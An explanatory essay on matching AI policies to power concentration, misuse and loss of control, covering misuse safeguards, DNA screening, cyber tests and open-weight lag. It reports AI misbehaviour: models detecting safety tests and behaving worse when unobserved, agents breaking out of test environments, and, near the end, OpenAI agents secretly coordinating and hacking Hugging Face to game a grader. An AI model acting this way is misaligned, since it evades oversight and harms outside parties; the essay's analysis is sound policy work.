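# Which policies fit which AI risks: concentration of power, misuse and loss of control

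## What are the three risks, and what makes a policy fit one of them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers the laws, company rules and public spending that societies use to try to benefit from AI while avoiding serious harm. It mainly concerns general-purpose systems, in which a single model can draft letters, write software, explain virology and, with the right tools, work through long tasks on a computer under little supervision. Almost a billion people use such systems for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

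The gravest AI harms that researchers and governments discuss fall roughly into three groups: concentration of power, misuse and loss of control. A common view is that politics should deal with concentration of power, security with misuse, and technical research with loss of control. Whether that pairing holds depends a good deal on how one defines the risks, and people define them differently.

### Who causes the harm, and whether they mean to

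Concentration of power means that a small group, company or government gains power through AI that others can no longer check or take back. The people who cause it already run a state, an army or a firm that trains AI models. They intend to gain power, though not necessarily to hurt anyone, and much of what they do to get it may be legal. For example, a president who commanded a fleet of autonomous armed drones would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse an order.

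Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to harm others. The culprit is usually someone outside the company that built the system. For example, since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior US officials and get at accounts, information or money. This case appears in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China.

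Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Usually no human intends the harm. In 2026, a system that OpenAI was testing bypassed its controls and affected real infrastructure. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models.

Not everyone would count that incident as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a fuller wording from the same report, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", and prefers it because catastrophes need separate response plans. By that standard, no loss of control has happened yet. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus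 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the evidence as being about component abilities, with current systems not capable enough for full loss of control. The wider definition is more useful for choosing policies, since a policy has to work while control can still be regained.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The World Internet Conference sets no fixed size or training budget for the label because the boundary moves with the technology. Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on guarded servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and a model released this way is called open-weight. The developer cannot recall a published model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it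 without monitoring.

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, in practice large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A lone attacker cannot afford that and has to rent, steal or download a frontier model instead. Concerns about concentration of power focus on the few organisations that can afford to build one.

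### Three kinds of instrument

Political instruments divide, limit or check the authority that people hold. Examples include a law that bars police from using AI for mass surveillance and the forced break-up of a dominant company. Security instruments deny hostile actors access to a capability or limit the damage they can do with it. For example, a filter can block answers about making pathogens, and a vaccine programme can reduce the harm from an attack. Research-based instruments fund, require or act on research into whether people can understand AI systems and keep them under control. They include public funding for interpretability (the study of what a model computes internally, and why) and a rule that no developer may release a model until certain evidence about its behaviour exists.

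These labels describe how an instrument works, regardless of who issues it. For example, a law that requires laboratories to secure their model weights is a security measure. People can easily miss this distinction when they argue about whether "regulation" can solve a problem.

### Where the division comes from

In the late 2010s most analysts divided AI risks into misuse by people and accidents, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a structural perspective. AI can change the conditions under which people and states compete, and this can cause harm even if nobody misuses AI and every system behaves as designed. Their examples included markets that tip towards monopoly.

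Six years later Dafoe was among the authors of Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
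- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interplay of many people, organisations and systems, so that changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

They divide risks by which actor has the bad intent, because measures against a bad human actor differ from measures against a bad AI. They leave structural risks out of scope because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to create.

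The scheme has a large gap, although Shah and colleagues do warn that their risk areas are not exhaustive. Suppose the head of an AI company uses a perfectly obedient model to take over a government. On a literal reading, this is not misuse, because the developer intends it. The model does as it is told, so it is neither misaligned nor mistaken. The risk is not structural either, because a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented it.

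In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing inside a data centre. He asks what a national security adviser should fear and lists five risks. The country might have hostile aims of its own (autonomy risks). Terrorists and other rogue actors might use it to cause destruction (misuse for destruction). A dictator or a company might own it and use it to dominate everyone else (misuse for seizing power). Even by trading peacefully, it might wreck the labour market and concentrate wealth in a few hands (economic disruption). Finally, the speed of change might destabilise societies in ways nobody foresees (indirect effects). His innovation is to split misuse by who does it, small outsiders or established powers.

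Two international assessments from 2026 sort the field differently again, and neither gives concentration of power a heading of its own.

| Scheme | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structure, in part |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural risks, in part; out of scope |
| Amodei | Misuse for destruction | Autonomy risks | Misuse for seizing power; part of economic disruption |
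| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | No heading |
| World Internet Conference | Misuse and criminal risks | Catastrophic and existential risks | No heading |

Adam Jones wrote about these categories while at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. He suspects such omissions occur partly because companies and governments find it awkward to write about risks in which they are the culprits. Amodei admits to the same awkwardness before saying that AI companies, including his own, might seize power.

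### Four questions about fit

Measures to reduce risks are harder to sort than the risks themselves. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and researchers. Four of the frameworks did not link their measures to particular risks, and two did so only implicitly. The team tried grouping measures by the risk they address, then chose an arrangement based on the stages of a system's life and the difference between technical and human measures, because more measures fit it. They call mapping measures to risks a critical next step.

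Whether a policy fits a risk depends on the actors involved as well as on how urgent and reversible the harm is. The World Internet Conference sensibly proposes containing fast-spreading harms at once, monitoring slow ones, and testing in advance for anything that society could not undo. But a coup and a runaway AI system are both urgent and hard to reverse, and the same measures are unlikely to work for both. Fit can mostly be judged by answering four questions, and much of the material for answering them comes from *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

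Whether a policy fits a risk depends partly on whom it stops or checks. That party may be a hostile stranger (misuse), the AI system itself (loss of control), or the people who lawfully control the system (concentration of power). Even a well-designed policy can be a poor fit for a risk if it acts on the wrong party.

*At what point can anyone reach them?* Courts need an identifiable defendant within their jurisdiction, as LawAI points out, and anonymous attackers, foreign states and autonomous software do not meet that condition. A government then has to act earlier, on somebody it can reach. Chips offer the clearest opportunity because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that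 the leading factories use. The drawback of acting so early is that a limit on chips restricts medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work.

Whether a policy fits a risk depends partly on whether the remedy already exists. A law can order a company to do what engineers already know how to do, such as restricting who can copy the weights, but it can't order them to discover something new. For example, Shah and colleagues would like to delete dangerous abilities from trained models altogether, but report that the technique remains elusive. Where the remedy is missing, a government can pay for research or forbid the activity until the research succeeds. Simply ordering companies to be safe produces paperwork rather than a remedy, and LawAI warns that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none because it creates an illusion of oversight.

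*Is the body that enforces the policy itself a source of the risk?* Keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands often takes a strong central authority. Amodei ranks the actors he fears could use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with leading AI industries, then other non-democratic states with large data centres, then AI companies. Nearly every body able to enforce an AI policy is on that list. This matters much more for a rule about who may own the most capable model than for a rule about pathogens.

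### A trial case: mandatory testing before release

Testing and auditing make up the largest group of measures in the collection by Saeri and colleagues, at 127 of 831. There are eight protections against conflicts of interest, which relate to who holds power inside a company. The team cautions that how often a type of measure appears does not show how important it is. Suppose a law requires developers to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and to withhold any model that fails.

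The law does fairly well against misuse. It applies to the developer at the last moment before a hostile user gets access, though it never applies to the user. An open-weight model can't be recalled, so for such a model this is also the last moment at which anyone can act. Suitable testing methods also exist. Shah and colleagues describe a sequence in which testers first check whether the model has the ability to help cause severe harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, and a red team, meaning people who play the attacker, tries to get past them. A real attacker may put in far more effort than an employee would, so the red team gets compensating advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. If it still fails, there is some reason to think outsiders will fail too. However, results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, a problem the *International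 AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap, and a thief who takes the weights before release bypasses the procedure entirely.

Testing for loss of control means testing the model itself, and the model may behave differently because it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, recognised some of its safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internals so that it processed a test as real use, it behaved worse. A good score may therefore mean that the model behaves well or that it detected the test, and telling these apart is an unsolved research problem. Tests of ability are more reliable, provided the model isn't hiding what it can do, because a model that cannot do something dangerous is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies.

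Timing is also a problem, because a duty that begins when a model is released comes too late for harm that occurs during testing. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the models affected outside systems from within test environments. Anthropic had misconfigured its environments.

The law does little to prevent concentration of power, because that risk comes from the developer or the government behind it, and the test examines neither. A model that always obeys its owner and resists every outsider would pass, but an owner bent on domination would want just such a model. That owner could also avoid the test by keeping the model for internal use, since the duty applies only on release. Testers might catch one form of this risk, a model with a concealed loyalty to particular people, though they would face the same problem of hidden behaviour as before. And if a government agency decides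 who passes, it gains a say over who may have the most capable systems, which could concentrate power further.

The same statute therefore works fairly well as a security measure against misuse, but hardly at all as a political measure against concentration of power. Its value as a research-based measure against loss of control depends on science that does not yet exist.

### Competition and the last step before harm

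Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to this kind of sorting before the current categories existed. They argue that talking about misuse and accidents focuses attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the tool or the system that failed. Policymakers then address only that step, though the causes may lie much further back.

Their best example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors', and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More research on machine vision would not have prevented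 the death.

Competition also puts pressure on safeguards against misuse. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons, and Amodei says they account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. He notes that no rule requires companies to keep them, and each company could save money by dropping its own. Preventing misuse is therefore partly a problem of competition, which a legal duty on all companies can address but a better classifier can't.

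Competition is less of a problem for the three-way division than it first seems. It makes each of the three risks more likely but isn't a separate way for people to come to harm, and the question about where an actor can be reached can be answered with a point early in the chain. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe harms that belong under none of the three risks. If AI helped one state track another's nuclear submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even though nobody had misused AI, lost control of it or gained unchecked power through it. A policy that fits all three risks could still leave such a war as likely as before.

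### What solving alignment would leave unsolved

Jones supposes that research fully solves alignment, by which he means that AI systems do what their makers intend. He argues that two large problems would remain, and he adds a third, about how people keep any economic leverage once AI produces most of the wealth.

One problem is coordination. The first organisation to deploy advanced AI stands to gain so much that it may not take the time to apply even a known solution properly, and a careful organisation that slows down gives careless rivals an advantage. The other problem is the distribution of power. Whoever controls systems that outperform people at most work controls most of what an economy can produce, and is then close to military and political dominance. Ordinary regulation would have trouble restraining an actor with overwhelming technological superiority. Publishing the weights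 would not obviously help, because dominance would pass to whoever owns the most compute and the danger of misuse would return.

A developer who skips alignment endangers itself along with everyone else, but self-interest will solve the coordination problem only if the developer believes in the danger and can act on that belief under pressure. Engineers at Uber, for example, turned off a working brake.

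The point about power depends on what "alignment" means. If it meant acting in the interest of humanity as a whole, an aligned system would refuse to serve a usurper, and much of the problem would disappear. Jones answers that this definition makes the political problem part of the technical one without solving either. A system that faithfully serves its creators may be very good for them but bad for everyone else.

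Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reach a compatible conclusion. They argue that misaligned AGI threatens catastrophe and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, which they would reduce through good governance, among other things. Like Jones, they rely more on argument about future systems than on observation. Still, their logic is hard to dispute, because an AGI's obedience protects people from the AGI itself but not from whoever gives it orders.

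### What is left of the three-way division

The three risks are still worth separating because a policy has to act on a different target for each. The target is a hostile outsider for misuse, an AI system for loss of control, and a lawful owner for concentration of power. A policy that works against one of these targets does not affect the other two.

The three risks are not always easy to separate, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that loss of control could happen because people deliberately release a highly autonomous system, or gradually, as AI systems gain more economic, cultural and governmental influence. The gradual kind would be hard to distinguish from a concentration of power among the systems' nominal owners. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They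 advise applying the measures for both misuse and misalignment in such mixed cases, which seems right.

The claim that each risk calls for one kind of policy is weaker, because Amodei's own proposals don't fit it. For autonomous AI, he begins with research on training methods and interpretability, and ends by calling for legislation because competition will make it ever harder for companies to focus on the problem. His first proposal for preventing a seizure of power is to deny China advanced chips, which is a security measure. We have to judge risk by risk whether a kind of policy matched to one risk also works against another. Misuse is the easiest to start with because its remedies are the most mature.

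## Which policies reduce misuse?

To do serious harm with a frontier model, an outsider has to get access to it, get useful help from it, turn that help into a working weapon or cyberattack, and then get past whatever protects the victim. Safeguards can target each step. AI developers run the early safeguards, while the later ones depend on DNA suppliers, software companies and every organisation with a computer network. The early safeguards are usually quicker to put in place, but most of them stop mattering once somebody publishes an equally capable model.

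### Safeguards in the developer's hands

The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is to filter the training data. The developer removes dangerous material, such as detailed work on making viruses more dangerous, so that the model never learns it. This is attractive for open-weight models because it doesn't require the developer to monitor the model afterwards. Filtering fails if the model can work out the missing material from related science, or if the user can find it elsewhere. It also does little to prevent hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to fix a software flaw as to exploit it.

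Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some add classifiers that check requests and answers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks, which limits both methods. For example, a phishing attacker trying to trick people into giving away their passwords may ask the model only for a persuasive email, and so may a marketing department. Narayanan and Kapoor think this limitation is inherent, and conclude that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model.

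Phishing is the example that best supports this argument, though. Few people outside specialist laboratories need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so a classifier can block such answers with little effect on everyone else. The argument is much stronger for cyberattacks than for pathogens, because a company's own security staff and its attackers often ask for the same things.

Classifiers also work only while the developer hosts the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of open-weight models. AISI and its American counterpart later examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier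 US models by a wide margin* (2026).

Tiered access partly solves the problem of context by adding information about the user. The public gets a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and organisations that pass an identity check get one that refuses less. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. In November it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter safeguards on riskier cyber help and extra vetting for anyone who wants wider access, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (2026) reports. OpenAI claims that these protections reduce the risk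 of misuse.

Safeguards and tiered access may well reduce misuse, but there is little independent evidence of how much. AISI tested both Astra models with the cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but doesn't measure how well the safeguards hold. Tiered access fails if a vetted user is dishonest or careless with an account, or if a competitor sells the same ability without checks. It also fails if too few defenders are vetted, since a small hospital needs help with its network at least as much as a large bank does. Whoever keeps the list of vetted users decides who may use the strongest tools, which is itself a form of power.

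All of this assumes that nobody steals the weights. A developer can protect them by keeping few copies, giving few employees access, limiting how much data can leave its servers and watching for unusual transfers. These measures can stop ordinary criminals but are less likely to stop a foreign intelligence service or a trusted insider. The developer can't recall a stolen copy any more than a published one, so a single theft is enough to defeat the protection.

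How much a thief gains from stealing a model depends on how far ahead it is of open-weight models. If open-weight models are four months behind the best closed model, stealing that model gives the thief roughly a four-month lead over someone who waits for an open equivalent. Weight security therefore matters most for a model with abilities that no open model is close to matching, and a developer that withholds such a model has a particular duty to guard it.

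### From instructions to a working pathogen

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs more than instructions. They may also need custom DNA, which specialist companies make. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous organisms, and its staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. An important advantage of screening is that it works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

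Screening fails when a supplier doesn't do it, when the database lacks a dangerous sequence, or when the attacker already has the material. Legally requiring every supplier to screen would therefore probably achieve more than improving the software at suppliers who are already careful. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, recommends better screening and tracking access to dangerous materials. It also recommends having trusted experts try to get past these checks to find gaps before attackers do.

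Even with the right materials, the work takes practical skill. The best evidence on whether AI can replace that skill is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. In the summer of 2025 they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that doctors use in gene therapy.

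The team randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The judges didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The models frequently gave participants wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

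Nine successes are too few to show that AI does not help novices. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When the team pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that AI helps modestly, and a very large benefit is unlikely for these users and models.

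Two features of the trial's design matter for policy. First, the team supplied the equipment and materials, including the DNA fragments, so the trial left out screening, which an attacker would also have to get past. Second, the participants were novices. A trained biologist can spot model errors that a novice would often miss, and so might get much more out of the same model. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described models as better than PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting. The trial suggests that such results overstate what a beginner can do at the bench, but it did not test what an expert could do.

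The models are also now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The results suggest that hands-on work was still a serious obstacle in 2025. This is a good reason to strengthen the physical checks while the obstacle remains, but not to remove the classifiers.

### Cyberattacks, where the model can do the work itself

Computer-based tests are much more realistic for hacking than for biology, because a hacker needs no laboratory or supplier and an AI model can carry out the whole attack. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber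 ability that AISI had seen. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of these simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026).

Designers of earlier cyber ranges planted weaknesses in them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used Zero Energy, a company network that the institute built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every attempt that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

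The cost also fell quickly. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, few organisations that hold anything valuable can rely on cost to deter attackers.

AISI lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. The testers had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small and didn't use the cloud services that most companies now rely on. A mistake in the setup also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that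 AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

These caveats mostly concern detection and first entry. The result is still strong evidence that a model without safeguards can find its own route through a well-built but unmonitored network. Many real networks are worse protected than this one.

The tests themselves can do harm. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then restarted most of its testing around the beginning of October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government that relies on such tests to decide who gets a model has to pay for secure places to run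 them.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Haigh advises organisations to defend against these attacks by disconnecting systems that don't need the internet and taking offline any old ones that nobody can update. He also advises them to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, watch continuously for intruders, and keep tested backups. He admits that none of this is new. The tools exist, and the difficulty is getting every school, council and hospital to use them.

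In late November, an attack disabled many of the online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, and millions of benefit claimants still could not use them on the fifth day. TRT Haber and Engadget both describe the attack as AI-powered, but neither explains what part AI played, and the government had not said who was behind it.

Even patching, the most basic defence, has a weakness that AI makes worse. Skilled readers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and users stay exposed until the update reaches them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026), a collection of research summaries, includes an October report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can respond by shortening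 the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which AI developers cannot do for them.

### How long restricted access lasts

Restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from attackers only until an open-weight model matches them. AISI and the research organisation Epoch AI have both estimated how long that takes.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
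| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each need a particular cyber skill, Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so by its figures the gap has narrowed.

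The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares scores on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests that everyone can see. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The later Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on the hardest exploits. AISI also cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026.

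Nobody has found a reliable way to stop open-weight models from catching up. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of training. Chinese companies developed the leading open-weight models in these tests, so American or British lawmakers could not simply order the developers to keep the weights private.

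Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. At first, most people who want to use a large open model have to rent servers, so a cloud company can check who they are. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match frontier models within about a year, and people who use those can avoid the check.

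### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities will appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This is a rough projection from older models, and the evidence on the hardest tasks suggests it may be too early. But a hospital that prepares by June loses very little if the model doesn't appear until December.

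A large software company can use this time to search its own code with the restricted model, fix the flaws it finds and send out updates. If it releases updates monthly, it can do this four to seven times before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. An ordinary company can find out which of its systems are connected to the internet, disconnect those that don't need to be, protect its administrators' accounts and check that its backups work. DNA suppliers can update their databases and close gaps that expert testers have found.

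Some defences take longer. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software, and replacing it requires money, a contract and often retraining staff. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast. A four-month or seven-month restriction on a model would have ended before they were approved.

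Defenders also benefit from the extra time only once they can use it. If Anthropic or OpenAI gives a model to a few dozen large companies, those companies get the full head start. A town council benefits only if someone passes on the resulting fixes and helps install them. Withholding a model from everyone, including defenders, only postpones the problem. A good restricted release therefore includes a plan for who gets access, what they will repair and how the repairs will reach people outside the programme.

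The process starts again whenever a new frontier model is released, with new flaws to find and another few months to fix them. Governments should budget for this as a permanent cost, much as they do for flu vaccination.

### Deny access or build resilience?

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should put most of their effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open weights. They argue that such policies rely on a single barrier, which leaves society unprotected if someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train. Maintaining that barrier, they say, would take increasingly harsh controls. Nuclear nonproliferation could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to make and replace, but they see no equivalent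 for AI.

Computer security provides historical evidence for strengthening defenses instead of restricting access. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders have better access to their own systems. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the lasting response was better browsers, faster patching and rewards for people who report flaws, not restrictions on access to computers.

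AI can also help defend against attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics within a week.

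The problem raised in that reply is the main weakness in the case for resilience. The older tools found flaws, but a person still had to turn them into an attack, while in the Zero Energy test the models did both. Defenders may well gain the advantage eventually, as they did with worms, but Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that the earlier transitions were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

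They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these. They see this as a reason to improve government. It is also a reason to keep restrictions in place until those defences are built. They concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. So the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks, and is mainly about whether to accept stronger measures, such as a ban on open weights, after the short run.

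Which policies reduce misuse depends on the harm. The case for resilience is clearest for fraud and phishing. Models that can write a convincing email are already widely available, so it is too late to restrict access to them. Each attack does limited damage, and banks and email providers can adjust their filters every day.

Resilience also suits flaws in widely used software, after a short period of restricted access to the AI model. The company that maintains a browser can repair it for hundreds of millions of people within weeks. Once users have the repair, restricting the model adds little protection against that flaw and deprives defenders elsewhere of a useful tool.

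The value of restricted access is harder to judge for hospitals, councils and power grids, which can fix their weaknesses, but much more slowly than attackers move. Each month of delay helps these organisations more than it helps a software company. But a few months won't be enough unless someone pays for the work, so restricting access without public money mostly wastes the extra time.

The case for denying access to AI capabilities is strongest for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Such an outbreak spreads quickly, human immune systems can't be patched like software, and a single successful attack could kill millions. Blocking detailed help with these pathogens also inconveniences far fewer legitimate users than blocking help with cyber tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since dangerous information is already online and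 the same controls on materials work in either case. They are right that the controls are the same, but if AI increases the number of people capable of an attack, those controls have to stop more attempts and have more chances to fail.

Screening DNA orders, the control that critics of restricting access to AI models favour most in biology, also works by denying access. It restricts materials instead of models, and it relies on the kind of physical bottleneck that these critics say AI lacks. Screening will keep working after open-weight models catch up with closed ones, so of all the measures against biological misuse it has the strongest case for new funding and a legal requirement. Closed models should keep their classifiers as well. The hardest choice is whether to release open-weight models with strong biological abilities, because a release can't be undone. Developers should have to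 test for those abilities first, and keep the weights private if the tests show that the model could seriously help someone trying to cause a pandemic.

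## Which policies reduce loss of control?

Laws against misuse can often require a specific safeguard, such as checks on DNA orders. Lawmakers can't do this for loss of control, because no known method can assure them that a highly capable AI system will stay within its instructions. AI companies and outside evaluators both admit that the science of testing is far from good enough to ensure this, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

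Research comes first because most other policies depend on its results. But even before the research is finished, governments can decide who sees the results and who may stop a system when the results are bad or missing.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI had given its agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible, and intended each agent to work alone. But about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

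No person had asked for the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents broke in as part of their search for ways to get false answers past an automated marking system. They had been hacking through other systems for two months before anyone realised. They also got into a cluster of OpenAI's computers and obtained credentials that exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

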